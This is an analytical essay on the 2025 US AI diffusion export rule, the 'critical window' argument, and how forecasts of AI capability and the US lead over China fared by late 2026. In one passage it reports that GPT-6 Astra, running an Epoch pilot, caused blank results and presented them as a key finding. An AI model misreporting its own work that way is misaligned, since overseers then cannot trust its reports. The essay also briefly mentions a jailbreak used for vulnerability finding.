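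The window could be the time before companies finish choosing where to build. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is a large investment that can't be moved, and the places that attract the first ones may attract later ones too. The warnings against offshoring from Sullivan, Biden and the fact sheet all fit this meaning, as does the fact sheet's phrase "keeping frontier training at home". So does the executive order on American leadership in AI infrastructure that Biden issued on 14 January, the day after the rule came out. But none of these officials said the choice of sites would soon be final. Sullivan's comparison with chips and batteries partly counts against this meaning, because he said the United States had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to bring those industries back, which suggests that offshoring can be reversed at great expense.

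Finally, the window could mean the time remaining before the president left office at noon on 20 January. Fox Business's account of the question and Sullivan's remark about having the rule in place both support this meaning. At the 13 January briefing, speaking of foreign policy generally, Sullivan also called a transition "a time of risk" and urged Americans to take every opportunity available "in this critical period". Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told the Associated Press that the Biden team "weren't quite done with some stuff" and had left their successors a difficult problem.

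A president's approaching departure puts a deadline on other policies as well as AI. The same briefing opened with student loan relief for more than 150,000 borrowers, which was unrelated to any turning point in technology. Officials could still have been sincere about China, because people often finish work to meet a deadline while believing it is urgent for other reasons.

Taken literally, the phrase "critical window" refers to the lead over China, because the official applied it to China and then estimated the gap. The end of the presidency best explains why the rule appeared on 13 January and not, say, in March. The arrival of powerful AI and the siting of data centres would make the government's case important if it were right, but officials largely left listeners to make those connections themselves.

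### The argument step by step

Put together from the preamble and the remarks of January 2025, the critical-window argument runs as follows.

1. Very capable AI is near. Only officials said this, in Sullivan's report of what developers projected. BIS made a weaker claim in the preamble, that the next generation of models would make certain attacks significantly easier.
2. The United States leads China by months. Only officials said this. In the preamble BIS wrote of American leadership without measuring it.
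3. Reaching the frontier takes compute on a very large scale. BIS stated this in the preamble, where it treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do.
4. Where companies build that compute now will decide who controls the most capable AI. This is implied. Officials warned against offshoring, and BIS wanted the largest clusters in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, but nobody said that the decisions of these few years would settle the matter.
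5. Therefore the United States should restrict where companies may place large-scale compute, and should do so now. BIS stated the restriction in the preamble. The "now" came from officials.

The first two premises are about time, and only officials stated them. The third and fourth are about location and draw on the written case for the rule. The preamble's case for controlling large clusters holds without the claims about time, but it would have held equally well in 2026 or 2028, so the argument for acting in January 2025 depends on those claims.

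The third premise is also a little stronger in the press release than in the preamble. A proxy can be useful even if some developers find ways around it, but the release describes large chip clusters as "necessary" for training the most advanced models. The argument requires the stronger version, because limits on large clusters would do little to protect the lead if a Chinese developer could reach the frontier with a small one.

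Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. One missing premise is that being ahead when very capable AI arrives would bring a lasting advantage. If China built an equivalent system six months later and the two countries were then level, the American lead would have been useful but would hardly have decided the future. When Sullivan spoke of China "determining the future of AI on the planet", he assumed that one country could do so. The Axios column based on his interview says instead that there would be no single winner, and that once one country made a huge advance others would soon match it, by hacking and spying if necessary, much as the Soviet Union had matched the atomic bomb. It is unclear whether this was Sullivan's opinion or the reporters'.

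The preamble gave no reason to think that one generation of models would be decisive in this way. Sullivan's remark suggests a possible reason. A model that outperformed human experts in physics, biology and engineering could plausibly speed up further research, including research on AI, and a short lead might then grow. But as far as the reports show, officials did not make this argument.

A second gap in the argument is that a short lead over China is a reason to keep chips from Chinese companies, but does not by itself justify limiting how many chips companies can buy in newly restricted countries such as Poland and Brazil. Officials could justify those limits in two ways. They could say that chips sold to such countries would end up serving Chinese developers, which is the point of Sullivan's remark on smuggling and remote access. Mills made a version of this argument to the Associated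 Press, saying that Chinese companies had used data centres in the Middle East and Southeast Asia to build models with technology they could not import. Officials could also say that frontier training must not move to those countries, whoever did it. The first argument follows fairly directly from the lead over China, while the second would hold even if China were far behind.

Whether the forecasts in the first two premises came true is a separate question, which the events of the following two years can help answer. The argument also does not weigh the drawbacks of restricting placement. It would support a restriction that had none, but the governments and companies that objected in January thought this one did have drawbacks.

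### Minutes and months

It is odd that no one had to obey the new restrictions for 120 days if every minute counted. That is two thirds of the shortest lead the official mentioned, and a little over a fifth of the longest. Data centres had a year to meet the most demanding security standards, which is twice the shortest lead. According to Sullivan, the government had already spent most of a year writing the rule.

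BIS delayed compliance partly to give companies time to study the rule, but it also gave a legal reason in the preamble. The Export Control Reform Act calls for the agency's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Because the rule put new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry, BIS concluded that delaying compliance would best serve American technological leadership. It said the delay would provide transparency and predictability but did not mention timeliness, which a critical window would seem to make the most important of the three requirements.

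Raimondo and Sullivan's reasons had more to do with the handover. Raimondo said on the call that the rule was very complex. The Washington Times reported that she hoped the next administration would use the 120 days to listen to experts, industry and partner countries. She expected that their views might lead the new team to change the rule. Sullivan told the White House briefing that the comment period was there so that the new team would not have to act immediately.

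These are good reasons for a long comment period, which Raimondo called "extraordinary". It was long but not unheard of. The Washington Times notes that, according to the Office of the Federal Register, agencies often allow one or two months for comments on proposed rules and may allow six months or more for complex ones. But a long comment period does not require a long delay in compliance. Because this was an interim final rule, BIS could have enforced it immediately while taking comments. Instead, it chose to end both the comment period and the compliance delay on 15 May 2025.

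BIS explained in its published answers to questions that the rule's licence exceptions and authorisations took effect immediately, so that companies able to move quickly could use them. The new restrictions were not due to apply for four months. During that part of what officials had called a critical window, the rule's practical effect would therefore have been to make some shipments easier.

The timetable can be defended on two grounds. The earlier controls on China stayed in force, as did the licence requirement that BIS had extended to several dozen other countries in 2023, so the delay did not give Chinese companies four months of unrestricted purchases. BIS also said that it would count exports from 1 January 2025 against each country's allocation. A country that bought heavily before May would have had less room under its cap afterwards, which made a rush of orders less attractive.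 The count would not have prevented a rush entirely, because it could not recover chips that a supplier had already delivered.

How serious the delay looks depends on which window officials had in mind. If they feared that China would close the gap by stockpiling chips, four months without new limits was a real concession, and "every minute counts" was an exaggeration. If they were worried about where companies would build the next large data centres, the delay mattered much less. A company planning a site in January would not need most of its chips until well after May, and it would already know what the rule allowed. If officials expected powerful AI within a few years, a 120-day delay was tolerable as long as the rule then worked as intended.

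The timetable best fits the end of the presidency. To meet that deadline, the rule only had to be law by 20 January, and compliance could come later. Once the rule was in the Federal Register, the next administration would have to decide to rescind it, whereas it could have ignored a proposal. But this also meant that protecting the lead depended on people whom Sullivan had informed but not persuaded.

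## The two forecasts: expert-level AI soon and a short American lead

The case for acting in January 2025 rested on forecasts that AI would soon surpass people in several sciences and that the United States was, by a senior official's estimate, six to 18 months ahead of China. By December 2026, AI had reached expert level mainly in work where a computer can check the answer. The United States still led, but by most measurements its lead was near the low end of the official's range, and it had not become decisive.

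### Where the forecast of expert-level AI came from

Sullivan did not name the developers he meant, but the heads of two leading companies had recently published similar forecasts. About a week before the call, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had gone into more detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026, but that it might take much longer.

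Anthropic repeated the forecast once BIS had invited comments on the rule. In Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April 2025, the company wrote that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It gave such systems four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
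- the ability to use every interface open to a person doing digital work, from text, audio and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet;
- the ability to reason through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would;
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

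This definition is demanding, since a system that could out-think any chemist but couldn't run an experiment would fail it. Amodei went further in his essay, where he expected a developer to be able to run millions of copies of such a system at once, each working faster than a person. Anthropic left this out of its list but kept his phrase for the result, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies matter to a contest between countries because a single system would probably not change much.

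Anthropic was less consistent about dates. It expected someone to build powerful AI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Elsewhere in the comment, it wrote that such AI might emerge "by 2027" or could be 18 to 36 months away, between late October 2026 and late April 2028. These dates are too loose for the forecast to have failed by December 2026, but one can ask how much of it had come true by then.

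In the comment, Anthropic also said why a short lead should matter so much, which officials had not done. It wrote that the "strategic window for export controls is now" and that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". This is the boldest published form of the critical-window argument, in which the window closes when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic argued at length that chips would determine who developed it first, but barely argued that being first would give a nation such an advantage. It also had a commercial interest, because limits on Chinese developers' computing power hold back its competitors.

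### How much of the forecast had come true

The forecast did best in mathematics, where AI's results were arguably worthy of a Nobel Prize, if the field had one. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, the user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025. In cryptography, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that one of its models, working with a single researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review.

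A program can check a proof or test an attack, which helps explain why progress was so fast in both fields. Developers have made large gains in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

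The best evidence on whether models can work alone for "hours, days, or even weeks" comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. But by then public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

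Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so in software, models had reached Anthropic's "hours" and "days" but not its "weeks". At that rate they would pass a 40-hour week in about two more months. The 27-hour figure is uncertain, however. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

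Doubling the time a task takes people also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30, so models could get from one to the other with little improvement. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons look less impressive, but it hardly affects the growth since March 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

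A more serious objection is that an employee who succeeded only half the time would not keep the job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates he used were extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, not measured directly by METR. The extrapolation may account for some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than thirtyfold. Real work is also messier than a test, and people notice failures that a test would miss.

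METR's results show a similar divide between checkable work and work that takes judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own jobs. In February 2026 one of its researchers gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. By October the group had a larger set of tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, where 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. One failure came in a pilot experiment, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra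 allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models, a mistake that a good graduate student would have caught.

In November Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about level on Epoch's benchmark index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task from the October test because a model could usually do it in one try. A gap remains, but it narrowed noticeably during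 2026.

AI agents score lower on tests of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects an agent can complete to a client's standard, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5 percent when the index launched. Claude Fable 5, a model from mid-2026, completed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Many of the projects require visual skills that a Nobel Prize winner might also lack, so the index measures breadth of skill more than exceptional intellect.

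Models were also good, though not yet reliable, at operating ordinary computer software through the interfaces people use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes per task. None of these tests covers laboratory equipment, robots or factory tools.

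No model therefore had all four of Anthropic's properties by the end of 2026. Models had the reasoning ability in mathematics and parts of computer science, could work alone for days on well-specified software tasks, and could use most interfaces most of the time, but they lacked the judgment of a "highly capable employee". Sullivan's version is harder to judge because two of his three examples, physics and biology, depend heavily on experiments, and an AI that excels at proofs may still be a mediocre experimenter. He was right that something extraordinary was close. Believing the forecast in January 2025 would have been closer to the truth than dismissing it as sales talk, although believers would have been wrong about which skills would come first.

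### What a lead in months measures

A lead in months is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current best score on a test. If the best Chinese model scores 60 in September and an American model first scored 60 in February, the lead is seven months.

The measured size of the American lead depends on the test. A trailing developer that has trained its model hard on similar questions will look closer than it is. Analysts can usually compare only released models, so a developer with a stronger private model is further ahead than its public score suggests. The pace of progress also matters, because if it doubles, a seven-month lead represents twice as much progress as before.

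The official on the press call considered American leadership fragile, particularly in models, Defense One reported. The lead in chips was longer, as the figures in Anthropic's comment show:

| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Power (watts) | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
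| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

Huawei's chips performed slightly better per watt than Nvidia's at the start of the decade but were half as efficient by 2024. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei planned to ship in May 2025, was still slower than Nvidia's 2022 H100, a lag of more than two years. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity, but it also had trouble making the chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that only a fifth of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects.

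Total computing power is a third quantity, because a country with worse chips can buy or make more of them. The American lead in it is the hardest of the three to measure, because Chinese companies also had American chips, some of them smuggled, and could rent more abroad. In 2024 alone, Nvidia sold China about a million H20s, a weaker chip designed to stay within the export limits. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, points to trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, and at that price $3 billion would buy roughly 125,000 of them, though smugglers charge more and newer chips cost more. Trade figures don't record chips rented abroad.

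A rough calculation shows that the official's range for models was reasonable. Anthropic cited Epoch's estimate that, since late 2021, American developers had increased the compute used for their largest models fivefold each year and Chinese developers threefold. Epoch considered some of the underlying figures speculative. If developers in both countries used the same amount of compute in late 2021, American developers were using about 4.6 times as much as Chinese developers by January 2025, since (5/3)³ ≈ 4.6.

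Chinese developers may also have got less out of each chip. Anthropic quoted an estimate by Liang Wenfeng, founder of the leading Chinese developer DeepSeek, that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, and up to four times once their less efficient use of data was counted. Multiplied together, these handicaps come to a factor of between 9 and 18. Fivefold yearly growth in American compute, combined with the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later estimated, gives a factor of 30 a year. At that rate, American developers would make up a 9- to 18-fold gap in about eight to ten months (ln 9 / ln 30 ≈ 0.65 years and ln 18 / ln 30 ≈ 0.85 years).

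Every input here is uncertain, and there is no sign that officials did this calculation, but it does show that their range was consistent with what people knew about compute at the time. By the same calculation, the lead should have grown to about a year by the end of 2026 if the growth rates had held and Chinese developers had become no more efficient.

### DeepSeek R1 and the measurements since

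DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, eight days after the call and the day the administration left office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored about level with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in mathematics and coding. R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and under seven weeks after the full version was released in early December. Both gaps are shorter than the official's lower figure.

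The American lead remained, however. OpenAI had already announced results for o3, a stronger successor it had not yet released, and R1's results concerned one kind of ability. But R1 did show that a Chinese company could quickly reproduce a new method once it knew the method worked. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, which put the model outside the diffusion rule's controls.

People drew opposite conclusions about export controls from R1. Anthropic called it an example of China's reliance on American chips. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted them, and Liang had described the chip embargo as a problem for the company. On this view, R1 depended on a stockpile that would become outdated. But DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on only about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which suggested that a good team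 could come close to the frontier with far fewer chips than the largest clusters had. Both readings can be right, because a lack of compute can be the main constraint on a developer and still set it back by no more than a few months.

Later measurements mostly agree with each other:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. The best American models did better on almost every test, by the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI reported a difference in scores there, which does not translate directly into months.
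- Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its capabilities index. The gap had varied between four months and 14.
- The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-source and foreign models were four to seven months behind the American frontier, according to CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, an article from the summer of 2026.
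- In October 2026, the best model with published weights scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed-weight models of six to seven months earlier, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 23 October, reported.

The last two estimates do not compare China with the United States directly. Mantell and Stewart's compares published with unpublished models, and the British one groups foreign models with open ones. They are still useful because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, but they would miss a strong Chinese model that its developer kept private. American developers also hold models back. When Anthropic limits a model to selected organisations or uses one only internally, a comparison of publicly available models understates the American lead.

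The official's range was therefore about right for January 2025, though its upper end was a little high. The most recent estimates put the gap at four to seven months by mid-2026, half or less of what the growth in compute alone would imply. Chinese developers may have become more efficient, used more American compute than Epoch could count, or trained their models on the answers of American ones. They may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these contributed, which matters for policy because better enforcement could reduce smuggling, but chip controls can't stop developers from finding more efficient methods.

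China had not caught up with the United States by July 2026, eighteen months after the press call, because both countries had kept advancing. The upper figure for the American lead was therefore not the time China would need to catch up.

### Whether a short lead becomes a lasting one

A short lead could become a lasting one if AI speeds up AI research, and evidence that it does appeared in November 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was about 1.3 to three times as fast, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR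 saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She assumes that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the acceleration must come from efficiency, so efficiency growth must more than double. Cotra estimated that efficiency would have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widened the range to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

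Researchers find better methods by thinking and by running experiments, which need compute. Cotra used a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of each. Doubling progress through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raised the nine to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the one before. She noted that Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve.

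If only American developers had this help, their lead would grow quickly. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and doubles its speed for a year while the follower keeps its old pace. The leader makes 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from seven months to 19. If the acceleration is also self-reinforcing, as Cotra considered possible, the gap grows even faster. This is the strongest support the critical-window argument has received since 2025, but officials did not have it when they made the argument.

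The calculation assumes that the follower does not speed up, but a follower can also use AI in its research, including the leader's public models. If its progress starts to accelerate when its models reach the level at which the leader's progress accelerated, the lead stays at seven months. The leader now makes more progress in seven months than it did before, so its lead grows in ability but not in time. This larger gap could be decisive only if the leader used those months to do something irreversible, such as disabling a rival's weapons. Neither officials nor Anthropic described any such act.

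Compute could end this symmetry. A developer short of chips can copy the leader's methods but can't run as many experiments or as many copies of its models. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the benefits of the rule would compound because countries stuck with older chips could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. Stewart points to Epoch research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. If AI comes to do most of the research, the number of copies a country can run may matter more than the talent of its researchers, and the American advantage in chips would then matter more than it did when DeepSeek built R1.

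The evidence for acceleration also concerns only one company, and the public can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Anthropic presumably believes, then, that rivals could use its methods if they leaked, which is a reason to doubt that a lead will last.

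The evidence so far suggests that followers can keep up. The American lead did not widen between January 2025 and mid-2026, even though American developers had more compute throughout. According to Epoch research that Stewart summarises, the price of any given level of AI performance was also falling faster than that of earlier transformative technologies. But the measurements end just as the acceleration at Anthropic becomes visible. If AI-assisted research does widen the lead, comparisons of public models in 2027 should show Chinese developers taking longer to match each American release. If the gap is still about six months at the end of that year, that would be strong evidence that AI-assisted research does not widen the lead.

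### The directive of June 2026

The government acted on the abilities of particular models in the meantime, though under a different administration and with a different tool. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

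The letter cited national security without details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that let users find software flaws with Fable 5. The company replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This account comes from the restricted company, but CyberScoop also reported that older commercial, open-source and Chinese models had the same abilities. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government had lifted the controls by 1 July, and Anthropic said they originated in a report by Amazon researchers.

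The directive was stricter in one respect than the diffusion rule, which restricted where companies could store a model's weights but let foreign customers use the finished model. The reported worry was misuse, and the order covered allies' citizens as much as China's, so the directive is closer to the preamble's concern about attacks made easier by better models than to the talk of a race. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, doubted that such restrictions gain much time when rivals are only months behind. "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years on this," he told CyberScoop, and he was not sure that any small delay to adversaries was worth the effect on law-abiding defenders.

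## Why frontier training was to stay in trusted countries

A validated American company would need permission to train a frontier model in Warsaw but not in Madrid. Officials justified that difference by how far they trusted each country, and the American lead over China does not explain it. Most of their reasons would have applied in any year. The main exception was the fear that AI infrastructure would become established abroad, which also best explains the restriction on training.

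### What "trusted" meant

Outside the United States, frontier training was to stay in "closely allied countries", as Sullivan put it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release. Under the rule, a country was trusted if it was on the list headed "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries", available in AGORA. The list names the Tier 1 places without giving reasons, and the binding text does not define a close ally or a trusted country.

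In the preamble, which Gibson Dunn quotes, BIS gave two criteria for the list of trusted countries. Their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies", and had built technology ecosystems that would lead companies to use advanced AI to serve security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States.

The diversion criterion concerns whether a government licenses re-exports, checks who really receives the goods and prosecutes smugglers. The ecosystem criterion is much vaguer, because it concerns what companies in a country are likely to do with AI once they have it. A country could meet either criterion and fail the other. For example, a close ally with a weak licensing office could pass on ecosystem but fail on diversion.

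Companies could also earn trust individually. To become a validated end user, a company had to show that it had no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of arms-embargoed countries and had procedures to prevent anyone from seizing its chips. An ordinary company based in a Tier 1 country only had to sign a certificate about how it would use the chips.

### Why headquarters counted as well as location

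A Chinese company could easily have got around a rule based only on location by setting up a subsidiary in a country without restrictions and ordering chips there. BIS had already extended its licence requirements in October 2023 to stop this, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

BIS therefore looked at where a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, had its headquarters. For Chinese companies, this test applied before the diffusion rule and continued after it. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied. Two administrations applied the test, and it would make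 sense even if China were ten years behind.

The diffusion rule also applied the test to companies from Tier 2. Without it, a Brazilian company could have avoided Brazil's cap by having a subsidiary build a cluster of any size in Germany. The subsidiary could then have sent the weights of any model it trained there to its parent within minutes. BIS therefore thought that subsidiaries posed an even greater risk with weights than with chips.

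The concern applied inside the United States too. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Artificial* (2025) describes a warning to American cloud companies about US subsidiaries of companies from outside Tier 1. If a cloud company trained a controlled model for one of these subsidiaries, it was supposed to ask whether the subsidiary meant to export the weights.

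The location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to who controls it, since a Chinese investor can influence a firm based in Singapore or Dublin. BIS partly addressed this by requiring validated companies to report ownership stakes and debts held by companies from arms-embargoed countries, except for very small investments in listed companies.

### Smuggling, rented chips and stolen weights

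Smuggling is one reason for a government to care where chips go. A Chinese buyer who can't get a licence can pay someone in a third country to order the chips and forward them, and BIS can't inspect every warehouse. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the limits on Tier 2 as an admission of this problem. The limits would leave fewer surplus chips in circulation to smuggle.

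The rule also steered large purchases towards companies that would count their chips twice a year. National validated end users had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. One suggested method was to time signals between the chips and secure servers nearby, since the signals take longer if a chip has been moved far away.

Small orders were a weak point. A buyer could receive about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country cap. Thirty buyers ordering the maximum would have received 51,000, slightly more than the cap. BIS treated companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, required a certificate from each buyer, and closed the exception to distributors. Such checks work better against careless exporters than against people who set up shell companies to deceive regulators.

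The case against smuggling holds for as long as the United States withholds chips that Chinese companies want and can't get at home, whether or not the window is short.

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The Carnegie Endowment traced the diffusion rule partly to worries in 2023 that Chinese institutions were using cloud services abroad, or building data centres through shell companies in countries that could still import chips. This problem is not tied to a short window either. It is more an argument for checking customers than for choosing locations, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Frankfurt as easily as one in Kuala Lumpur.

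The rule restricted customers only narrowly. Validated companies needed permission from BIS to rent out chips to companies based outside Tier 1 for training models above the weights threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on roughly 2,000 chips, which would have taken about four years to reach that threshold at 40 percent of an H100's top speed. A Chinese developer could therefore have rented enough computing power to train a similar model without triggering the restriction.

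Theft of model weights is a better reason to care about location, because the host government controls the territory around a data centre and people inside the building can reach the machines. BIS required guards or intrusion detection, server rooms without windows, and checks on staff. Every new model carries this risk, so the reason also applies at any time, though it would matter more if one generation of models were decisive.

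The risk of theft does not explain the restriction on training. A validated American company could store the weights of a controlled model in its own data centre in Warsaw if the site met the security standard. It could also fine-tune the model there, using up to 25 percent as many operations as the original training had taken. But it needed permission to train a new controlled model there. Training exposes some extra secrets, such as the developer's methods, but BIS required companies to protect those as carefully as weights. The finished weights are more valuable to a thief, and BIS was willing to let companies keep them in Poland.

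### The fear of offshoring

The restriction makes more sense as a response to the fear that AI would move abroad, as chip and battery manufacturing had. According to CSIS, companies build where electricity is cheap, permits come quickly and governments offer incentives, and those places are not always reliable partners of the United States. A place that gets the first large cluster gains power lines and experienced staff, which make it a better site for the next.

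Carnegie also described a desire for the United States and its closest allies to keep "physical control" of the ability to develop and deploy the most capable systems. A host government can tax a data centre, inspect it, cut off its power or seize it. Washington could then refuse to supply replacement chips, but it could not easily get the data centre back.

These concerns depend on time in different ways. Economic dependence builds up slowly, and a country can undo it, though not easily. A government can try to prevent it in any decade, although this is easier before companies have built abroad. Physical control matters most if very capable AI arrives while the clusters are still in use. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a cluster built abroad in 2025 could be important in 2027 but hardly in 2035, even if its buildings and power supply last longer. The forecast of powerful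 AI in the "very near future" would therefore have made physical control a considerably stronger reason for the rule. China's distance behind the frontier matters much less to this concern.

When BIS wrote the rule, the United States still had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and Tier 1 as a whole had more than three quarters, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS. The rule's limits were thus close to the existing distribution, and their main purpose was to preserve that distribution as companies expanded.

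Limits on building abroad also do not create capacity at home. Carnegie argued that the rule made sense only if the United States reformed its permitting and energy policies so that companies could build there. Otherwise, a company that couldn't get enough electricity in Tier 1 might build less.

### The 50, 75 and 7 percent limits

Universal validated users were Tier 1 companies that could build in most countries under a single approval. To address the fear of offshoring, BIS set numeric limits on where they could keep their computing power. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a requirement in the export regulations. The table applies the limits to an American company that owns one million H100-equivalents.

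| Location | Share of the company's AI computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50 percent | At least 500,000 |
| All of Tier 1, including the United States | At least 75 percent | At least 750,000 |
| All Tier 2 countries together | At most 25 percent | At most 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7 percent | At most 70,000 |

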